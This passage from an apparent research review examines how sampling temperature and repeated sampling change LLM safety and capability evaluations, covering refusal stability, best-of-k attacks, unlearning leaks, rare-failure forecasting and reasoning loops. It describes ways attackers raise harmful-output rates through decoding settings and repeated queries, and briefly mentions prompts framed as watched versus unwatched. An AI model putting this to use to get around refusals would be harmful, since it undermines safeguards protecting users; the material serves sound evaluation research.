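Some of the drop in compliance at higher temperatures could come from coherent responses. Suppose a prompt leads to compliance 40% of the time at T=1.0, a partial answer 35% of the time and a refusal 25% of the time, and one token decides which. Compliance is the most likely outcome, so the model complies every time under greedy decoding. By the softmax formula, it complies 54% of the time at T=0.3 and 43% at T=0.7. Raising the temperature therefore reduces compliance on such a prompt even when every response is coherent. The copyright requests in Larsen's test had divided labels of this kind.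 To find out how much of the drop comes from incoherent text and how much from coherent responses, someone would need to relabel his saved responses with a separate category for incoherent text.

Incoherence becomes a much bigger problem above T=1.0. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at T=1.5 and 99.97% at T=2.0. A safety score at T=2.0 with the default settings would therefore have been based almost entirely on incoherent text. They switched this model to stricter truncation before the main test.

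As Howard and colleagues note, earlier work found that attackers can get harmful answers from aligned open models much more often by changing decoding settings. These attackers choose the worst settings, so the results don't show that ordinary use at T=1.0 raises the average failure rate.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Larsen's largest has 12 billion parameters, and he leaves open whether models of 70 billion or more behave the same way. The largest model Howard and colleagues tested is Qwen3.8-27B. Xie and colleagues tested models with over 400 billion parameters, but their main results use a single temperature for most models, so they don't show how those larger models respond to a change in temperature.

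Larger models didn't reliably keep more of their refusals at higher temperatures in Howard and colleagues' tests. On WildJailbreak, the largest of the three prompt sets, Qwen3.8-27B kept only 84% of its greedy refusals at T=2.0, the lowest figure for any model. At T=1.0, it gave coherent non-refusals on more of its refused prompts than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version was the most stable, but the smallest was more stable than the middle one. The models also differ in training and truncation settings, so a comparison of only seven can't establish a trend with size.

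Another gap is that Howard and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever a model supported it, while many current frontier models reason by default. A model that reasons before answering might correct a bad first step and go back to refusing, or its reasoning might reach different conclusions on different runs. Researchers with enough hardware could test this on large open-weight models.

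## Repeated sampling and the search for rare failures

Howard and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt at T=1.0 to find coherent answers to prompts that models had refused under greedy decoding. Drawing ten responses at T=0.3, or only one at T=1.0, would probably have produced fewer such answers. Temperature and the number of responses both affect how many rare failures a test detects, and several studies change both at once.

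### How many responses a rare failure needs

If a prompt has failure probability $p$ and its responses are independent, the chance that all $n$ responses are safe is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each response has a probability $p = 0.001$ of showing the failure, 1,000 responses give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the number of responses $n$ must satisfy $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $n = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, $n$ is about $3/p$, or 3,000 responses here.

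Lowering the temperature steeply raises the number of responses needed to find a rare failure. Under the two-outcome formula, a rare failure with probability $p$ at T=1.0 has a probability close to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 roughly squares the probability. The table gives the number of responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

| Failure probability at T=1.0 | Test at T=1.0 | Test at T=0.7 | Test at T=0.5 |
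|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 203 | 1,083 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,100 | about 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 58,000 | about 3 million |

A tester at T=0.5 can still find the 5% failure by sampling more responses, but finding the 0.1% failure would take more responses than most budgets allow. At T=0, extra responses differ from the first only when server noise changes the output. Real responses don't follow the two-outcome formula exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many more responses a lower temperature requires.

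Even at T=1.0, a few repeats aren't enough to find rare failures reliably. Larsen found that three runs recover a prompt's usual label about 95% of the time, but they have only a 14% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

The same equation shows how small a failure probability a clean test can rule out. If $n$ responses contain no failure, the failure probability is unlikely to be above about $3/n$, because a higher probability would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean responses, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.1%. If it is exactly 0.1%, though, the next 3,000 responses have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure.

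The limit applies only at the temperature used in the test. Under the two-outcome formula, 3,000 responses without a failure at T=0.5 are compatible with a failure probability of about 3% at T=1.0.

### Repeated sampling at several temperatures

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) begins with a calibration test of one small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it. With 100 responses per prompt at each temperature, the failure rate was about 5.5% at T=0, 6.8% at T=0.7 and 7.6% at T=1.0.

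Because the number of responses stayed fixed, this is a fair test of the rate claim, and the claim held for this model. But the rise was only 2.1 percentage points, and most of the failure rate was already present under greedy decoding. Broadwater calls the differences statistically stable because he had so many responses. That is reasonable for these prompts, but as Miller's variance argument implies, repeating them reveals little about how the model would respond to others. Broadwater himself says the calibration wasn't meant to estimate general risk or compare models.

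Broadwater reports exactly 100 unique samples for every prompt and temperature in the calibration, but it is unclear whether "unique" means different texts or separate records. If the texts all differ, the T=0 setting may not have taken effect, because greedy runs often produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, got only 80 different responses in 1,000 greedy runs. If he means separate records, the figure shows only that the data were complete.

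The main comparison covered GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 225 prompts, five from each of about 45 AIR-Bench risk categories. Broadwater first imitated a standard benchmark by sampling three responses per prompt at T=0. On average, 14.4% of responses failed. Three models failed at rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth at about 32%. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed.

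He then drew 100 responses per prompt at T=0, 50 at T=0.5 and 20 at T=0.8, reasoning that higher temperatures need fewer responses because intermittent failures show up sooner. The mean failure rate can still be compared fairly across temperatures, though it is noisier at T=0.8. Comparing the number of prompts that fail at least once is unfair, because each prompt has five times as many chances to fail at T=0 as at T=0.8.

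Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time at T=1.0. By the two-outcome formula, it fails 0.28% of the time at T=0.5 and 2.5% at T=0.8. With 100 responses at each temperature, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 24% at T=0.5 and 92% at T=0.8. With Broadwater's schedule, the chances are 13% and 39%, so the schedule makes the spread claim look weaker than it is. Twenty responses are also too few to show that a prompt is safe, since a prompt that never fails in 20 tries could still have a failure probability of up to 14%.

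Broadwater found that models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability when he sampled them repeatedly, and that some models changed places in the ranking. He also found that estimates needed more responses to stabilize at higher temperatures.

His explanation of why shallow tests look too optimistic is less convincing. He reports that measured failure probabilities rose as he added responses and levelled off after about 20 to 50, but an average failure rate shouldn't rise just because there are more responses. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, the expected estimate is 5% from either one response or 100, though the estimate from one response is much noisier. The share of prompts with at least one failure does grow with the number of responses, so a shallow test misses some prompts that can fail, but it doesn't systematically understate the mean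 failure rate.

### One greedy response against many sampled ones

Joshi and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if any of $k$ responses is harmful, because an attacker can keep the worst one. If $q$ is the chance that a single sampled response is harmful, the prompt's risk under this definition is $1-(1-q)^k$, which is the same as the detection formula. If the greedy response is safe, the measured risk under greedy decoding is 0, however large $q$ is.

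Their safety experiment uses harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and similar collections, along with versions rewritten as stories or role-play. Each prompt has two framings, one stating that a safety team will audit the response and one stressing that nobody will see it. The decoding settings include greedy decoding with one response, sampling at T=0.7 or 1.0 with top-p 0.9, and generating sets of 8, 16 or 32 responses.

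Joshi and colleagues claim that the gap between greedy and sampled risk grows as models become more capable, but their main comparison doesn't isolate temperature. The 100-prompt test from the section on probability theory shows how much the number of responses can matter. In that test, 90 prompts each have a 5% chance of failure per response at T=1.0, and the other 10 each have a 60% chance. The table gives the expected share of prompts with at least one failure.

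| Responses per prompt | T=0 | T=0.7 | T=1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 32 | 10% | 44% | 83% |

A failure appears in 10% of cases with one greedy response and in 40% with eight responses sampled at T=1.0, but this comparison changes both the temperature and the number of responses. With one response at each temperature, the difference is half a percentage point. Temperature still matters when more responses are sampled, since with eight responses the share of cases with a failure is twice as high at T=1.0 as at T=0.7.

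The experiment's settings would allow fairer comparisons, such as one response at T=0 against one at T=1.0, or eight at T=0.7 against eight at T=1.0. Setting top-p to 0.9 would still be a problem, because it can remove the rare harmful openings that the argument is about. The paper also describes the values in one results table for its reasoning experiments as "simulated" in the caption. The formula doesn't need independent confirmation, but another group should confirm the paper's measurements before anyone relies on their size.

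### Leaks after unlearning

Greedy tests can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. Unlearning tries to remove information, such as private or copyrighted text, from a trained model without damaging the rest of its knowledge. A common test asks about the removed information and checks the greedy answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) instead sampled many answers from the model's token probabilities. It reports that every leading unlearning method tested leaked information under sampling, including methods that looked successful under greedy decoding.

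This again compares one greedy answer with many sampled ones, so it can't show which temperature is best for finding leaks. But it does show that a greedy answer that omits the secret is poor evidence of deletion, because an unlearning method can leave the secret with a substantial probability even when it is no longer the most likely answer.

Scholten and colleagues also replace the single pass-or-fail result with an upper limit on the leak probability. For a test that labels each answer as a leak or not, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact limit for a proportion. With no leaks in $n$ answers at 95% confidence, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, the exact form of the rule of three. The Clopper–Pearson bound also works when some answers leak. One leak in 3,000 answers gives an upper limit of about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% for none.

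Some tests score how much of the secret an answer reveals, from 0 to 1. For these tests, Scholten and colleagues give a second bound, which limits the chance that the next answer reveals more than a chosen amount. It is much looser than the bound for yes-or-no leak labels because it covers every threshold at once. If none of 1,000 answers exceeds the threshold, the second bound is 3.9% at 95% confidence, while the bound for yes-or-no labels is 0.3%. A tester who cares about one threshold fixed in advance would do better to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels.

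Their proposed remedy trains the model to be more certain of its answers to questions about the removed information, while keeping its other answers varied. *Leak@k* (2025) objects that good unlearning should preserve variety and still never produce the sensitive tokens. The objection has some merit because making the model more certain has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. It makes a leak rarer when a harmless answer is more likely, but would make a leak more frequent if it were the most likely answer.

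*Leak@k* also criticises Scholten and colleagues for averaging leakage over single answers when a user can ask many times. If every attempt carries a 1% risk of a leak, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the information. In an example from *Leak@k*, once the model samples the first sensitive token, it assigns much higher probability to the ones that follow. The two-outcome formula best describes leaks like this, which depend mainly on one token.

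### Forecasting from a smaller test

A developer that expects a billion requests can't run a billion in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for using a small set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a failure. The method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it fails. These probabilities are useful even when no sampled response has failed, because they distinguish a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time from one that fails once in a billion responses.

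Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts a tester would need to find a score that high, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, which predicts that the upper tails of many distributions become straight on this kind of plot.

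Along the line, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The values of $-\ln p$ are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, so the forecast failure rate for the worst prompt in 10,000 is 0.56%. The same step gives a forecast of 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

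The forecast holds only at the temperature used for the probabilities. Under the two-outcome formula, halving the temperature doubles $-\ln p$ for a rare failure, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts drops from 2.1% to about 0.04%. The slope of the line stays the same, so the worst prompt's failure probability still rises steadily as the number of prompts grows.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance that another model had written at T=1.0. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that a Claude model assigned to one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling responses. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast this probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000.

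The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority must have been very far off. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

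The forecasts were much closer in a smaller experiment that sampled real responses. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where failures were very rare, and checked for a keyword such as "bleach". The forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, according to the main text, though the appendix gives 0.12. The failure probabilities were higher in this experiment and the forecasts didn't extrapolate as far, which probably made forecasting easier. A response can also contain the keyword without giving usable instructions.

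Their results on total risk are the most relevant to testing at T=1.0. They estimated the chance of at least one harmful output when every prompt gets one response at that temperature. This chance could be high even when no single prompt had a high failure probability. If every prompt fails well under half the time, greedy decoding would usually show no failures, while users sampling at T=1.0 would regularly see them.

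Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, and they assumed that later prompts would come from the same source. Attackers who adapt their prompts would break that assumption. Fitting the line to only ten values also makes each forecast sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

### Rare failures that occur at T=0

No temperature setting will reveal a failure if the tester never sends the prompt that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the inputs. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

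The experiments used tiny models of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens or pieces of Python code. The true probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs per case. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the rare events even once.

The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the risky inputs and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger word that always causes the failure. A tester can include the word in half of the test inputs and count each resulting failure as 2 millionths of a failure. Half of the inputs fail, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in a million, and a few hundred inputs are enough. Finding the trigger word is difficult, and Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients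 (measures of how a change to the input would change the output) to do it.

Another of Wu and Hilton's methods doesn't need to find a trigger. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple bell-curve fit. Wu and Hilton scored every method with a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

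Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in that scoring. The loss is infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

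Parulekar and Liu also propose a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it can split a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. The method keeps the internal states that pass each step and generates variations of them for the next. When they weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates matter much more, and a safety team might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

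These methods differ greatly from ordinary safety tests because they predict a single token from small models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long responses or actions. For now, a tester who wants to find unknown weak prompts mostly has to try more prompts.

### How to spend 3,000 responses

Suppose a tester can collect 3,000 responses. At T=1.0, one in every 100 prompts of the kind being tested produces a failure 10% of the time, and the others never do, so the mean failure rate is 0.1%. The table compares four ways to divide these responses.

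| Design | Chance of any failure at T=1.0 | Chance of any failure at T=0.5 | Standard error of the mean rate at T=1.0 | Upper limit for one clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts once | 95% | 31% | 0.06 points | 95% |
| 300 prompts 10 times | 86% | 29% | 0.08 points | 26% |
| 30 prompts 100 times | 26% | 19% | 0.19 points | 3% |
| 1 prompt 3,000 times | 1% | 1% | 1.0 points | 0.1% |

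Running many prompts once each is the best way to detect failures and estimate the mean failure rate. It can't measure the flip rate or distinguish a prompt that fails 10% of the time from one that always fails. Running 30 prompts 100 times each measures each prompt well, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is weak. Running 300 prompts 10 times each is a sensible compromise because it only slightly reduces the chance of finding a failure and starts to show which prompts are unstable.

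Repeating prompts is the better choice when the specific prompts matter. A company with a fixed list of 50 known attacks could run each one 60 times, which would put an upper limit of about 5% on the success rate of any attack that never succeeded in those runs.

Judge errors are a serious problem when failures are this rare. With a mean failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 responses contain about three real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses adds about 60 false flags, so someone has to read the flagged responses. Missed failures also raise the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate. If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, the limit after 3,000 responses with no flags is about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

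The tester could also split the work into two rounds. Running 2,500 prompts once at T=1.0 gives a 92% chance of at least one failure and finds two or three failing prompts on average. The other 500 responses are enough to rerun each failing prompt about 200 times, which would usually measure a 10% failure probability to within about 4 points. These estimates should use only the second round, because the tester chose the prompts for having failed in the first. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar way to reduce sampling for their forecasts, by no longer sampling prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst.

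## How temperature changes capability scores

Repeating a prompt gives a user more chances to get a rare answer, whether harmful or correct. Temperature therefore affects tests of capability as well as tests of refusal. The results of these tests are connected because a model that becomes less capable can look safer.

Early evidence suggested that temperature hardly affects ability. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, with ten attempts per question at each temperature. They found no statistically significant change in average accuracy between T=0 and T=1.0 for any model. They also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its accuracy fell quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

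Their Kruskal–Wallis test could easily have missed a small effect. It treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, although the questions were the same, so differences in difficulty between questions obscure any effect of temperature. Seven of the nine p-values were above 0.95, a sign of this problem, since only about one in twenty should be that high if the test suits the data and temperature has no effect. The Friedman test that Larsen used on refusals would have been more sensitive, because it compares each question's scores across temperatures.

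Even so, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences between temperatures on two of ten subject exams, legal reasoning and mathematics. At T=0, the model tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten, while at higher temperatures it got some attempts right and others wrong. The average score on each exam stayed about the same, as did the average failure rate in some of the refusal studies.

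The effect also differs between models. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) examined several models on seven common benchmarks. La Rosa (2026) cites it in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* as evidence that the gap between greedy decoding and sampling on reasoning tasks depends on the model.

### Why more attempts favour a higher temperature

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare failure in k attempts, with $p$ as the probability of that failure.

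Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, with an 80% chance of success per attempt at T=1.0, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The two-outcome formula gives these average scores:

| Attempts per problem | T=0 | T=0.5 | T=1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 85.3% | nearly 100% |

Greedy decoding is best for one attempt, but it solves only the easy problems, however many attempts the model gets. At T=1.0, the model fails some easy problems on the first attempt, but within ten attempts it solves nearly all of them and about two thirds of the hard ones. The best temperature therefore rises with the number of attempts, but only up to a point, because real models become incoherent at high temperatures.

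Evaluators usually estimate pass@k from a larger set of samples. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimator is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 20, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@5 is 44.7%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives 41.0%, because that formula underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

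In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this estimator, which they credit to the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model. They tested whether coding models could use recently added or changed functions in Python libraries. They ran their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 1,670 tasks with different kinds of documentation, once with greedy decoding and 20 times at T=0.8.

| Documentation supplied | One greedy attempt | Pass@5 at T=0.8 |
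|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% | 61.9% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% | 82.0% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% | 84.9% |
| Everything available | 71.4% | 86.0% |

The columns differ in both temperature and number of attempts. When Liu and colleagues compared single attempts, sampling at T=0.8 did worse than greedy decoding, though the kinds of documentation ranked in the same order. The higher pass@5 scores came from the extra attempts. With usage examples, greedy decoding solved 67.2% of the tasks and pass@5 was 82.0%, so the tasks that greedy decoding missed but five samples would be expected to solve make up at least 14.8% of the test.

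Sampling didn't change the main reasons for failure either. Without documentation, the model failed to choose the right function on 83.1% of tasks under greedy decoding and in 81.9% of samples at T=0.8. But the reason could vary between attempts at the same task. In five samples per task, Liu and colleagues found more than one type of failure in 38–53% of the tasks with at least one failure, depending on the documentation. Shuffling the failure labels between tasks raised this to 61–80%, so the same type of failure does tend to repeat within a task, but one attempt isn't enough to show every way a model can fail.

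The benchmark shows how hard it is to establish that a model can't do something. Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the model failed it three times at T=0.8 without documentation. A task the model solves 20% of the time would pass this filter about half the time. The pass@5 score of 2.1% without documentation suggests that few such tasks got through.

### Models that break down above T=1.0

To test when higher temperatures make answers worse, La Rosa ran thirteen open models (1.7 to 12 billion parameters) at T=0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with reasoning off and no truncation in the main temperature comparison. Each model answered 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature.

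Six models, which La Rosa calls fragile, lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and three Qwen3 models) lost at most 10 points. The table shows the fragile models' results on MMLU-Pro, where La Rosa cut off answers at 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy at T=0.7 | Accuracy at T=1.0 | Accuracy at T=1.3 | Cut off at T=0.7 | Cut off at T=1.0 | Cut off at T=1.3 |
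|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 22% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 22% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 33% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 38% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 29% |

The fragile models lost accuracy mostly because they produced fewer usable answers. The share of answers that were unfinished or that the grading program couldn't read rose by 26 to 78 points, depending on the model. The share of finished answers that were wrong fell or stayed flat.

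La Rosa concludes that twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy at T=1.0, with Llama-3.1-8B the only exception. That count may be too high, because Llama-3.2-3B also lost several points at T=1.0 and its share of cut-off answers doubled. Hermes-3 lost almost 11 points, but this was probably noise, since it had no cut-off answers at T=1.0 and scored 42.7% at both T=0.7 and T=1.0 when La Rosa reran it. With only 50 questions, changes of several points are hard to interpret.

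Unlikely tokens seem to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score at T=1.0. In La Rosa's tests, the model averaged 39.7% with plain sampling and 50.8% with min-p truncation across several levels of quantization. No truncation method raised the robust models' scores by more than 3.3 points at T=0.7 or T=1.0. A safety tester can therefore probably turn truncation off for those models at T=1.0, to keep rare responses in the test, without making much of the text incoherent.

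La Rosa tested thirteen models, including all four of Larsen's. On GSM8K, where La Rosa used the same 512-token answer limit as Larsen, none of the four had noticeably more cut-off answers at T=1.0 than at T=0.7. This makes it less likely that incoherence explains the low compliance Larsen found at T=1.0, although temperature may affect answers to mathematics problems and harmful requests differently.

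Scoring only the answers that are in the requested format can make accuracy at high temperatures misleading. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 60.5% at T=0.7 to 78.9% at T=1.3. It rose because only 19 of the model's 150 answers at T=1.3 ended in the right format, and they were mostly to easier questions. Greedy decoding also scored 78.9% on those questions.

The same comparison shows that some models also made more real mistakes. Hermes-3's correctly formatted answers at T=1.3 were 47.7% accurate, while greedy decoding scored 64.0% on the same questions. For Mistral-7B, one of the robust models, the figures were 25.2% and 45.9%. Breakdown explains most of the loss in the worst-affected models, but a higher temperature can also make coherent answers less accurate.

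It is unclear why some models are fragile. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy. The software doesn't seem to be the cause, since Llama-3.2-3B lost almost as many points when La Rosa reran it in a different inference library at full precision. Even robust models like Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro at T=1.5.

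At temperatures where a model had broken down, the truncation method made a big difference to its score. At T=1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.0% with plain sampling, 16.0% with top-p at 0.95, 39.5% with min-p and 48.8% with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Turning on top-p may therefore not be enough to keep text coherent at a high temperature.

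All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business. La Rosa therefore tested three of the models on a second set from 14 subjects, and Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more accuracy than the two robust models. These were all small models, so the results don't show at what temperature a frontier model's accuracy would drop sharply.

### Positions where one token decides the answer

A model can also lose accuracy while its text stays coherent, because one wrong token can spoil a calculation. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measure this with sampling risk, the expected loss from replacing the greedy token with a sampled one at a single position:

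$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[R([x,v])\right]$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $R(x)$ is 1 if continuing greedily from $x$ leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result if the model samples the next token, $v$, and then continues greedily.

In one of their examples, a model calculating the cost of a girl's sports equipment reaches the words "So the cleats cost". The greedy token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while 30 leads to 105. If the model gives 20 a probability of 70% at T=1.0, 30 a probability of 20% and another wrong number 10%, the sampling risk is 0.3. It falls to about 0.09 at T=0.5 and rises to about 0.38 at T=1.3. Where the model is only choosing between "so" and "therefore", the risk is probably close to zero at all three temperatures.

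Troshin and colleagues took 100 correct greedy answers from Llama-3.1-8B and examined the positions where the most likely token was a whole number. Sampling was highly risky at some of these positions, especially where the model was uncertain. They trained a small classifier to predict risky positions and used greedy decoding at those positions. On three sets of mathematics problems, this gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p alone at higher temperatures, but the difference was small at T=0.5 and below.

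They started from correct greedy answers, so they could only find that sampling hurt or made no difference. When the greedy answer is wrong, $R(x)$ is 0, and sampling can only help or make no difference. Orly and colleagues found many questions that models got wrong with greedy decoding but solved fairly often at slightly higher temperatures. A benchmark's average score depends on the balance between these gains and losses.

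### Sparse and dense models

Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, while dense models use all of them. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested whether sparse models are more sensitive to temperature than dense ones. Three models answered 240 short arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of T=0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with no truncation.

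| Model | Type | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at T=1.0 | Main kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse, instruction-tuned | 30.4% | 30.3% | Wrong number (about 57%), invented steps (about 22%), extra text (12–17%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, instruction-tuned | 11.7% | 12.1% | Wrong number (100%) |
| OLMoE-7B | Sparse, not instruction-tuned | 5.8% | 3.8% | Extra text (nearly all) |

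Mixtral's results suggest that a sparse design doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to temperature. Grover attributes OLMoE's decline to its lack of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiment included no dense model without instruction tuning, so the decline could come from OLMoE's sparse design, its lack of instruction tuning, or both.

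OLMoE's low score may also partly reflect its failure to follow the answer format. Grover scored the first whole number in each response, and OLMoE almost always added other text. If it had answered "(45−12)*3+7 = 106", the grader would have taken 45 as the answer and marked the correct response wrong.

La Rosa's results show that instruction tuning isn't enough to protect a model, since all six fragile models were instruction-tuned. This doesn't conflict with Grover's results, because Grover asked for a single number and tested only up to T=1.0, while most of La Rosa's breakdowns happened above T=1.0 and in answers hundreds of tokens long.

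### Loops at low temperature

Lowering the temperature can also reduce capability scores, especially for reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

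All the reasoning models looped less as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Harder problems also caused more loops. At T=0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% of the time on easy ones. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little, so these results aren't an argument against greedy decoding in general.

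Student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, looped more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Their main explanation is that a model can learn to give an easy step a higher probability than the correct, harder one. Suppose that at some point in a proof, a teacher model makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student model learns to make progress 70% of the time but doesn't learn which of five possible next steps is correct, so it gives each one a probability of 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice at 30%, and greedy decoding picks it every time the student returns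 to that point. At T=1.0, the student tries one of the five steps 70% of the time, but the correct one only 14% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect by training small models to find paths through a network in which only one of five branches led to the goal. The models looped at low temperatures but much less at higher ones. However, in the basic version of the experiment, the models hadn't learned which branch was right, so their accuracy at higher temperatures was only about as good as guessing.

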